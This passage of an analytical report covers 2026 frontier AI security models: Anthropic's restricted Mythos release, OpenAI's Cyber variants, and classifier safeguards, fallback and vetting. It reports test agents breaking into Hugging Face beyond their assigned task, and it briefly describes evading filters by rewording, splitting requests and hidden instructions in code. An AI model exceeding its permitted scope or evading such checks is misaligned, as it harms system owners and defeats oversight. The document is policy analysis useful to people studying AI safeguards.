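The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how Mythos Preview changed the analysis in its last risk report. Anthropic publishes these reports regularly, and it must add such a discussion if it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report. Mythos Preview was well ahead of Opus 4.6, the strongest model in that report.

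The discussion in the system card covers four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that act against their developers' intentions, and AI that greatly speeds up research. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. For new chemical and biological weapons, it expected the risk to stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone, though with substantial uncertainty. Hacking was not one of the four dangers, but Anthropic withheld the model largely because of its security skills, though the policy did not require it to.

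The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic also broke the rule that did apply, because the discussion came too late. The dispute is partly about when the model counted as deployed. Anthropic released the system card with the announcement on 7 April, but many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by then.

Because the restriction was voluntary, Anthropic could also decide when to end it. In April it said it would release models of this class more widely only once it had better safeguards, which it planned to try first on a less risky Opus model. It did not promise to wait until partners had fixed what they found. How long the head start lasted therefore depended more on Anthropic's progress with safeguards, and on its competitors, than on how secure the world's software had become.

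### The head start in days

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. The CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about 16 days after the announcement.

| Days after 7 April | Release | Who could use it |
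|---|---|---|
| 16 | GPT-5.5 | Any customer, with strict safeguards on security work |
| 30 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 63 | Claude Fable 5 | Any customer, with dual-use security work blocked |
| About 210 | Weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone |

Axios judged GPT-5.5 "nearly as good" as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. The main evidence was AISI's simulated attack on a company network, but AISI had at first tested only an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one partners received.

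Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index of security benchmarks, so an ordinary leading model would have reached its level in early November. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, which corresponds to late July. The gap between them was therefore about three and a half months of normal progress, although the margins of error are wide. Sixteen days is a fair count of Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws, where its advantage was doubtful anyway. In writing exploits, its lead over any publicly sold model probably lasted until Fable 5 on day 63.

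The work also began before the 7 April announcement. Anthropic's staff had an early version of the model from 24 February, 42 days earlier, and used it to look for flaws in other people's software. That gave Anthropic 105 days before Fable 5 came out. Partners had between 63 and 105 days, depending on when they joined.

Repairs can easily use up all of this time. After someone reports a flaw, the maintainers have to confirm it, then write, test and release a fix, and every user has to install it. Installation alone can take from a few days to several months. If the maintainers need 30 days and the users another 30, a flaw that a partner reported on 7 April would be closed on most machines by day 60, just before Fable 5 came out. A flaw found a month later would be closed around day 90. Neither repair would be complete when GPT-5.5 came out.

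Releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what was wrong. ExploitBench, the test that used Chrome's engine for web-page code, gave the models such fixes, and Mythos Preview turned about half of the flaws into full exploits. Installing fixes slowly was already dangerous before AI could do this. In March 2017, Microsoft fixed the Windows flaw used by EternalBlue, an exploit developed by the US National Security Agency. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread through computers whose owners had not installed the fix.

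Organisations outside the programme had even less time. Anthropic promised a public report on the lessons of Glasswing within 90 days, but that deadline fell four weeks after Fable 5 went on sale.

### What safeguards on the public models change

GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 did not give the public the same help that partners got from Mythos Preview, which makes these sums less discouraging than they would otherwise be. Anthropic blocked dual-use security work on Fable 5, and OpenAI put strict limits on the public version of GPT-5.5. An attacker who bought either model on its first day got a capable system that would refuse, block or hand off many of the requests that mattered.

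The release dates therefore indicate the shortest possible head start over attackers. The actual head start lasts until somebody defeats the safeguards, gets into a partner's account, or obtains an equally strong model without safeguards. Nobody can predict when either of the first two will happen. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reported that at least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

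Safeguards also hinder defenders, since a hospital's security team with an ordinary Fable 5 account runs into the same blocks as a criminal. As public models improve, the gap between vetted and unvetted defenders depends less on who has the newest model and more on who is allowed to use its full capabilities, so the choice of whom to vet becomes more important.

### OpenAI's case for wider access

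OpenAI accepted most of Anthropic's premises but drew a different conclusion. It agreed that software is already vulnerable and that attackers are already experimenting with AI. In its April announcement, OpenAI added that people were getting steadily better results from existing models by building better tools around them and giving them more computing time. If that is right, risk rises even when no lab releases anything new, and holding back one model protects less than it seems to.

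OpenAI also objected to a lab picking its defenders by hand. It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and Fouad Matin, a security researcher at the company, told reporters, including Axios, that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". OpenAI's principle of "democratized access" is that anyone with a legitimate defensive purpose should be able to qualify through clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks. It wants to automate these over time.

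Two weeks later, OpenAI made "democratizing cyber defense" the first of five pillars in its action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*. In the plan, the company argued against restricting such models to a limited group of approved partners, as Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reported. But it did not want unrestricted release either. According to TechInformed, OpenAI called its middle course "controlled acceleration", in which access would also spread through intermediaries such as companies that run security for smaller organisations.

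The strongest part of this case is that the forty or fifty organisations on a short list can protect a lot of shared software, but they can't check the custom programs of every bank, hospital and town council. Owners left off the list have to check their own programs or hire someone who can.

Objective criteria solve less than OpenAI suggests. An identity check establishes who somebody is, which deters misuse and helps to trace it, but it does not reveal what they intend to do. A lab also still writes the criteria. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers because it thought models with fewer refusals needed tighter control. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published two days later, OpenAI said that capabilities should reach defenders broadly, but that access should grow with trust, validation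 and safeguards.

In April, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed mainly over whether safeguards were good enough. OpenAI believed its existing safeguards reduced the risk enough for broad release, and expected versions of them to work for its next, more powerful models. So it sold GPT-5.5 to everyone and restricted only the more permissive variant. Anthropic thought it needed better safeguards before it could sell a model like Mythos Preview. Once it had them, it did much the same as OpenAI, releasing Fable 5 to everyone with extra safeguards and Mythos 5 to partners with some of those safeguards lifted. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the two companies as converging on selective access.

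### The charge of fear-based marketing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that Anthropic's restricted release was "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million" (Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos*, 22 April 2026). Altman also suggested that some people in the industry use safety as a reason to keep AI in a few hands.

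The $100 million was the value of the usage credits that Anthropic had promised to Glasswing participants, so the joke is wrong about who was paying, at least at first. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. So Anthropic did stand to gain customers, and the announcement brought it a great deal of attention.

A common reply is that withholding a product is an expensive way to advertise it. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, the blogger foxphilip doubted that a company in fierce competition would spend more than $1 billion training a model and then forgo the income just for publicity. This argument would be stronger if Anthropic had withheld the model for good, but customers waited nine weeks for a model of the same class. The publicity from such a short delay might well make up for the lost income.

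The publicity also exposed Anthropic to political criticism. When the US government restricted the company's models in June, some of President Trump's allies blamed Anthropic for the extra scrutiny. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the investor David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council on technology, as saying that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and basically announced a "cyber weapon". A company that only wanted sales would have had reason to describe its model more carefully.

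Outsiders can't easily establish Anthropic's motives, but they can check whether the danger was exaggerated, as the charge implies. Outside testers found a real jump in exploit-writing ability. Some sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 was similar and its release had caused no catastrophe. But OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with strict safeguards, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview without new ones. Epoch AI examined the charge in detail and concluded that the capabilities were not just hype, and that making them widely available would probably force defenders to fix flaws much faster.

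OpenAI's releases also looked more like Anthropic's than Altman's remarks suggest. The company limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users eight days before his interview was reported, and GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure fifteen days after the report. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cited a source who considered GPT-5.5-Cyber roughly equal to Mythos. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the US government. The government had requested this restriction, and OpenAI said it should not become the long-term default.

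### Whether open-weight models make the restriction pointless

Vetting works only if attackers have to go through the lab. They can download an open-weight model themselves and remove its refusals with further training. If such a model is as good as the lab's flagship, restricting the flagship mainly inconveniences honest people.

Several writers expected this to happen quickly. Just Security argued that restricting release "only buys time", since Chinese companies had repeatedly matched American models within months, partly by training on those models' answers. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cited an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind. Eriksen thought it naive to assume that others couldn't replicate the results very soon, if they hadn't already.

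Eriksen may have been right about finding flaws from the start, since AISLE's small open models could already recognise some of them in April. Withholding Mythos Preview did little to stop a patient attacker from using such models.

However, AISI did not find an open model comparable to Mythos 5 at carrying out whole attacks on networks until it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November. That was about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which matches the estimate cited by IAPS. The lag in exploit writing may be longer.

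IAPS also cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. At that rate, a model seven months ahead is more than three times as capable. Seven months is much longer than the 16 or 63 days before comparable models went on general sale, and long enough for many fixes to reach users. The restriction therefore gave defenders time, although it could not stop the capability from spreading.

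But the open-weight objection gets stronger as a restricted model ages. Since November, attackers with enough computing power have been able to run something close to Mythos 5 in private. Refusing a legitimate security team that level of help now does little to hold attackers back, and leaves the team worse equipped than those attackers. The case for strict vetting is much better for Mythos 5.2, the current flagship, because attackers cannot yet download an equivalent. If open models stay about as far behind as they are now, a lab that wants to keep defenders ahead has to give them each new flagship soon after it is ready, and widen access to the older ones before open models catch up.

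## One model released under different safeguards

Since June 2026, Anthropic has sold each new flagship model under two names, Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted organisations. The 5.1 models followed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in September, and the 5.2 models came out in November. Mythos will do security or biology work that Fable passes to a weaker model.

OpenAI fine-tunes a separate security model, whereas Anthropic changes only the safeguards around its model, so it can tighten or loosen them without retraining. It did both within two months of launching Fable 5. The drawback is that the public product has all the abilities of the restricted one, so anyone who gets past Fable's filters can use the abilities meant for vetted users. Anthropic therefore made the filters broad enough to catch many harmless requests too.

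### A security request on Fable

Suppose a programmer thinks their company's login page has a flaw. To convince a manager, they ask Fable in the Claude app to write an exploit for it.

Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 models describes the two checks that follow. The first is a probe, which reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The probe screens all traffic and passes anything that seems related to security to the second check, the classifier. The results of both checks together determine whether the exchange is blocked. The classifier is slower, but it has to run on only some conversations because most have nothing to do with security.

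Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges, including ones disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its saved memory of the user. A user who asks for a summary of a folder could therefore trigger a block because the folder contains an old security report.

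When the classifier blocks the exploit request, Opus 4.8 answers in the same conversation, with a notice of the switch and a label naming the model. The conversation then stays on Opus until the programmer switches back. If they switch back to Fable without editing the original request, the conversation may move to Opus again because the request is still in it. If they turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation, and they can reword the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

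Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may not write the exploit either. If it also blocks the request, the programmer can reword the request or apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Fallback is more useful for requests that the classifier flagged by mistake or that a weaker model can safely answer.

Anthropic tested how much of Mythos's hacking ability Fable users can access. With fallback switched off, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the security tasks, although nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. With fallback on, Fable 5.1 does almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, because Opus 4.8 is the model carrying them out.

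Fable 5.2 still sends security requests to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic has released two newer Opus models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Biology requests go to Opus 5. Anthropic explains that the fallback model for biology must lack the abilities the company is trying to withhold, and the same logic probably keeps the newer Opus models out of the security route. A programmer who often needs help with security work may therefore do better to choose a newer Opus model from the start. In September, Anthropic recommended Opus 5, with approval from the Cyber Verification Program, for security work that Fable wouldn't do. Opus 5's safeguards also triggered less often than Fable 5.1's.

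### The same request on Mythos

If the programmer belongs to an approved security team and sends the request to Mythos, Mythos itself answers, because Anthropic has lifted the classifiers that would have stopped the request.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as having "fewer safeguards". The system card for the 5.1 models uses the phrase "no safeguards" to describe how the company tested Mythos to measure the full ability of the weights. The version customers get has some safeguards, but not the full set.

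Mythos keeps its trained refusals. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. It was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept a user's unproven claim to have permission. That is a weakness in security work, where an attack is legal only with the system owner's permission. Without the classifiers, more depends on Anthropic vetting users beforehand.

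The classifiers for other fields also stay on, so approval for security work does not cover virus research, or vice versa. Anthropic opened a scheme for biologists, the Life Sciences Verification Program, with Mythos 5.1. It is a little more cautious than Anthropic's June plan to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes safeguards designed for professional research and development, with all the others left in place. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the launch on 1 September.

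| Request | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 for security teams | Mythos 5.1 for life scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find flaws in source code | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Write an exploit | Hands over to Opus 4.8 | Answers, if the team's access covers it | Security safeguards still apply |
| Design a drug molecule | Hands over to Opus 5 | Biology safeguards still apply | Answers |

A drug company that wanted Mythos both for its laboratory and for its security team would have to apply to both programmes.

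### How often the difference matters

Anthropic judged Fable 5's performance "effectively the same" as Mythos 5's in sessions without a fallback, which made up more than 95% of sessions at launch. This is easy to believe, because no filter was triggered in those sessions.

The 95% figure is an average over all customers, so it is a poor predictor of how often any one of them will see a fallback. Someone who drafts contracts may never see one, but Anthropic warns people who use Fable for even routine security tasks to expect many. A session can also contain many requests, and a block in the middle of a long task may matter more than its share of the total suggests.

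Benchmarks give some idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance in other work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic ran Fable with its normal safeguards on, so Opus models finished some of the tasks, which probably accounts for much of the gap. On a related test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes this difference to the safeguards. The results show that the effect can be very small in one kind of technical work and noticeable in another, but because the tests are different, they don't show that it shrank between the two versions.

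Some interruptions have worse effects than a switch to Opus. In OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model can use a computer through its screen, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where a safeguard intervened.

### The app and the API

Developers who build Claude into their own software use its API, or programming interface, where fallback is off unless they set it up. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that, without fallback, the API answers a refused request with a technically successful response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". If the developer has not planned for this, the user may get an empty answer.

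When fallback is on, the API retries the request on the model that Anthropic recommends for that category, or on up to three models the developer chooses. Later requests in the same conversation go directly to the fallback model for about an hour, which avoids running Fable only to get another refusal. The response includes the name of the model that answered.

The setting applies to one request at a time. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn developers that there is no account-wide switch, so a "try again" button that builds its own request can easily leave the setting out. They also distinguish a classifier's block from the model's own refusal. Both come back with the same marker, and the category shows which classifier was responsible.

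In agentic work, several copies of the model may share a job. If a classifier blocks one copy, that copy moves to Opus while the others stay on Fable. The finished software can therefore contain work by both models, and developers have to check the usage records to know which model did what.

Anthropic's own apps tell users when Fable 5 falls back to another model, but in other companies' products this depends on the developer, and users may not find out at all. In *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a thread on the code editor Cursor's forum, a user suspected that Opus was doing some of the work but could see no sign of it. The reply confirmed that the editor had no separate indicator and kept showing Fable 5, although the switch did appear in the usage records.

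Fable 5 launched with restrictions on requests to help develop frontier language models, the kind that compete with Claude, and Anthropic did not at first notify users when these applied. It estimated that the restrictions would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and made the restrictions visible. Opus 5 now handles such requests, and users see the usual notice.

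Visible blocks help people who want to get round them, because someone who sees a notice whenever a classifier triggers can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. A company can compensate by blocking more widely, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives (harmless requests that a classifier flags) while it refined the new classifiers. Hidden limits allow narrower blocking, but machine-learning researchers then can't tell whether a poor answer is the model's best effort, so secretly weakening 0.03% of answers could make them distrust a much larger share.

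In June, Anthropic didn't charge customers for requests that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output. By September, it was charging for such blocks in biology, frontier model development and attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. It wanted to make mass testing of its safeguards more expensive, and chose the categories with the fewest false positives. It still doesn't charge for security blocks, which suggests that false positives remain more common there.

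### Harmless requests caught by the filters

Most of the false positives came from a deliberate choice. Security-related requests range from plainly harmless, such as fixing a bug, to plainly dangerous, such as writing a chain of exploits, with ambiguous ones in between, such as looking for flaws in some code. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifier to start blocking well inside the harmless part of this range, and calls the extra blocked part a "safety margin".

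The margin makes dangerous requests less likely to get through. It also limits the effect of jailbreaks, because one that moves the boundary only slightly unlocks only harmless requests that Fable would otherwise have blocked. Anthropic's staff and outside testers have generally found the safeguards very hard, though not impossible, to get round.

Security researchers were among the first to object. According to the French article *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, they complained that simple tasks such as analysing code set off the filters, which seemed to react to keywords. The classifiers are AI systems rather than lists of forbidden words, but their wide margin may have made them hard to tell apart from keyword filters.

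Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 list flaws in software and, in one case, write code demonstrating one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It did so before Fable 5 returned on 1 July from a suspension prompted by a US government order. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

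The change drew complaints within days. Antipov (2026), in *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру. «Восставшая из пепла» Claude Fable 5 разочаровала пользователей*, an article on a Russian security site, reported that the updated model was blocking programmers' requests even where there was no real threat. If Anthropic's tests were right, customers were interrupted more often so that Anthropic could block help that weaker models could already give.

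Fable 5's safeguards restricted biology even more. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms or test results. Anthropic argues that it would otherwise have had to delay the release for weeks or months while it improved the classifier, which would have made customers in every other field wait without helping biologists, who could already use Opus.

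Useful and harmful biology can also be hard to tell apart. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. A classifier given only the request would have trouble distinguishing that project from an attempt to make a poison.

The first big improvement came on 7 August. With advice from outside experts, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should allow and block, described the harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, with health and classroom questions benefiting most. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of new molecules still go to Opus 5, so Fable remains a poor choice for professional drug research.

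### Letting everyone search for flaws

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also changed which security uses it tries to block. Anyone may now use Fable to look for flaws in source code, but Fable still hands over requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), or search compiled programs for flaws.

Excluding compiled programs makes some sense as a way to favour defenders. A program's owners normally have its source code, while an outsider attacking a commercial product often has only the compiled version. The exclusion does not favour defenders of open-source software, whose source code is public.

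Test results published with Fable 5.1 also support drawing the line between finding flaws and exploiting them. In the latest version of OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic's test on open-source projects, three of the company's models found flaws about equally well but differed sharply in how far they could exploit them.

| Result | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz trials in which the model found a flaw | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
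| OSS-Fuzz targets it fully exploited | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 trials | 245 | 221 | 131 |

Opus 5 was already on general sale, and Anthropic allowed it to search source code for flaws. Stopping Fable from doing the same would have given little protection, because an attacker could have used Opus 5 instead. For exploits, however, Mythos had a clear advantage that Anthropic could still withhold. The test may make the models look more alike at finding flaws than they are, because it used starting points where a crash was already known to be possible. A better model could have an advantage in code with fewer or better-hidden mistakes.

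Anthropic expected users of Claude Code, its coding tool, to see about 60% fewer security interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with the previous safeguards. Part of that drop comes from allowing something Fable 5 blocked, so the drop doesn't mean the classifier became 60% better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. Anthropic also kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking than the old one.

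Anthropic had begun to lose business because of the interruptions. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly for this reason. The next version, Fable 5.2, reduced the interruptions again, blocking 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), which also reported that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as before.

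Users have gained from these changes, but the percentages measure only how much less often the filters intervene, not how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. A security professional who mostly works on exploits would notice little difference, because Anthropic still intends to block exploit requests on Fable.

### Using Mythos without prompting it

Claude Security customers can benefit from Mythos without being vetted, because they receive only its findings and suggested patches. The service moved from Mythos 5 to 5.1 and then to 5.2 as each came out. Customers of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations, can use the service once an administrator turns it on, and they pay for scans as ordinary usage.

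The programmer with the doubtful login page would select the repository that holds the project's code. If the scan found the flaw, the programmer would work on the suggested fix in Claude Code. A person has to review and approve each patch before it is added to the code.

Other companies' products can use Mythos in the same way. In August, Anthropic was working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into tools that hospitals, utilities and banks already used. Some of these tools ran on Opus models. The customer sees the tool's interface, and Mythos does one defined task in the background. A repair tool, for example, would return a list of patches. Anthropic argued that this was the fastest way to reach defenders, who would not have to learn a new system or build one.

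Anthropic rates this as less risky because the customer can't steer the model. Someone with a prompt box can reword a request, invent a harmless reason for it, split an attack into steps that look innocent individually, and learn from each refusal. The fixed output also reduces the risk, because a product that returns only patches would not pass on an exploit even if Mythos found a way to exploit a flaw during the scan.

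This is a sensible argument, but Anthropic did not quantify how much lower the risk is, and two ways to misuse such a product remain. The customer still chooses the code, and could hide instructions to the model in it. Anthropic and its partners have measures to keep Mythos within its task, and the company reported that Mythos 5.1 resisted hidden instructions better than Anthropic's earlier models on an outside test. The findings can also help an attacker. Anthropic describes Claude Security as a way to scan code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source project into their own repository, and a report on that copy would also describe flaws in other people's copies.

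The second problem matters less now that any Fable user can search source code for flaws. One advantage of Claude Security also matters less, because Fable 5.2 has the same weights as the model that runs its scans. The service still offers an organised scan of a whole project, with graded results and less chance that a classifier will interrupt the work.

In exchange, the customer gives up control of the investigation. They can't ask Mythos why a finding is serious, or have it test a running system or look for an intruder in a network. Without a working exploit, the programmer may still have to persuade the manager with only a confidence rating. If the programmer then asks Fable for an exploit, the classifier will send the request to Opus 4.8.

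## Specialised variants and how they compare

Anthropic would help the programmer with the doubtful login page by lifting a classifier. OpenAI has more often offered a separate model. In 2026 it released four models for security work, each fine-tuned from a general-purpose model: GPT-5.4-Cyber, GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber.

Fine-tuning can lead a model to carry out requests it could already handle but used to refuse, or to succeed at tasks it used to fail. Test scores may not distinguish these two changes, because a refusal usually gets the same zero as a failed attempt.

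GPT-5.4-Cyber, introduced in April, was less likely to refuse requests and had a new ability to analyse compiled programs. The preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, released in May, almost entirely changed the model's willingness to help rather than its capabilities. OpenAI described it as "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks" and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. It advised most security teams to use GPT-5.5 itself, with some of the classifiers relaxed.

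A variant that refuses less often can still be worth having. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor quoted in the University of Illinois' *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026), thought GPT-5.5-Cyber looked more useful for multi-step work, such as finding a bug, proposing a patch, running the tests and trying again. Alabi considered this more important than benchmark gains. A refusal halfway through such a job can waste the work already done.

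### Two requests about one flaw

In May, OpenAI published an example with three levels of access: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with relaxed classifiers for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The requests in the example were about a publicly listed flaw in common web software.

The user first asked for a working demonstration of the flaw, with documentation. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did not provide one. Either a filter flagged the conversation, or the model declined and offered defensive help, such as a way to check for affected versions. GPT-5.5 with relaxed classifiers wrote the demonstration.

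The user then asked to try it on a live website. This time GPT-5.5 with relaxed classifiers declined and offered to help check systems that the user's organisation owned, while GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to the user's request.

OpenAI needed a new model only for the second request. That request included no evidence that the user owned the website or had permission to attack it, but GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted it. With a model this permissive, OpenAI has to rely much more on the checks it made before granting access.

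### What later training added

The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in June and was also more capable. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that it scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. If OpenAI tested both models on all 898 flaws in that collection, the variant exploited about 120 more of them. On CyberGym, the variant scored 85.6%, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. The variant's gain over GPT-5.5 was smaller on this test, where Epoch AI suspects the best models are already near the ceiling.

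CyberMaterial attributes the 81.8% to the May preview instead of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 might have lost points by refusing some tasks, so a gain over it could partly reflect fewer refusals. The preview already refused less, so a gain over the preview would more likely reflect greater skill.

The biggest change in GPT-5.6-Cyber, released in August, was its greater willingness to respond to requests. It completed 95.0% of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced attack techniques, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI had built the older variant to refuse less, but security researchers complained that it kept refusing them. The test measures how often a model responds to such requests, so it is a poor guide to whether the answers work.

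OpenAI also compared GPT-5.6-Cyber's ability with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it came from, and the results were mixed:

- **ExploitGym:** GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known flaws into working exploits.
- **New flaws in open-source software:** GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at finding flaws, proving how much damage they could do and rating their severity.
- **Finding and reporting flaws:** Sol did better. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.
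- **ExploitBench:** Sol did better within the usual limit of 300 turns, and used fewer tokens. The gap narrowed when both models had 600 turns.

Part of GPT-5.6-Cyber's success with new flaws may come from refusing fewer tasks. OpenAI had removed Sol's outer filters for that test but not its trained refusals, and any task Sol refused would have lowered its score. Refusals can't have lowered Sol's score much on ExploitBench, because it still beat GPT-5.6-Cyber. ExploitBench is therefore the better comparison of skill, and GPT-5.6-Cyber's extra training did not help there.

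Customers' accounts also leave it unclear whether GPT-5.6-Cyber outperforms Sol. Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said in OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to finish over weeks of on-and-off use. He was comparing it with older models, so Sol might have managed the same work.

### Training a model to stay within its permission

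OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber for restraint. A model for security research has to attack systems, but only those its user has permission to attack. In July, agents in the company's test environments had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes the test that OpenAI built after the incident. The model gets a difficult assignment, surrounded by supporting services that are deliberately easy to break into. Any attack on those services counts as a violation. GPT-5.6-Cyber committed violations in 5.51% of runs (about one in 18), compared with 0.07% (about one in 1,400) for GPT-6 Cyber. When OpenAI added safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed none.

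This is a large improvement on a serious problem, but OpenAI designed both the training and the test, and customers' networks may differ from both. In September, OpenAI added a similar caution about Astra's alignment tests to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), noting that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The gain in ability is less certain. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber beat its base model, GPT-6 Astra, on most security tasks. The security company Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. Neither could break into fully hardened targets in OpenAI's challenges. In an early search of Firefox, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. This is good evidence that the model is useful, but only an equal search with Astra could show how much the extra training contributed.

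Moving from one general model to the next brought a much clearer gain. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had planted no flaws in these systems, so the models often had to find new ones. On CyScenarioBench, the test of complete attacks, Astra succeeded 59% of the time and Sol 27%. On tasks involving evading defences, however, Astra scored 52%, barely above Sol's 51%.

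GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on CyScenarioBench, two points more than Astra. Irregular tested Astra on only ten scenarios, so chance could easily explain a difference that small. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but each lab's scores come from different tasks, so the 15-point gap does not prove that Mythos 5.2 is the better attacker.

### Both designs in Daybreak

OpenAI now offers vetted partners both a general model with lighter safeguards and a specialised variant. In August, it divided Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue provided GPT-5.6 Sol, then the flagship, without its outer filters, and Daybreak Red provided the specialised variants. Many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

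By the end of November, Red included both designs, and Blue relaxed the safeguards only on older or smaller models.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
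| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

A malware analyst with only Blue approval therefore has to choose between GPT-6 Sol, which will refuse less, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is newer but has its usual safeguards.

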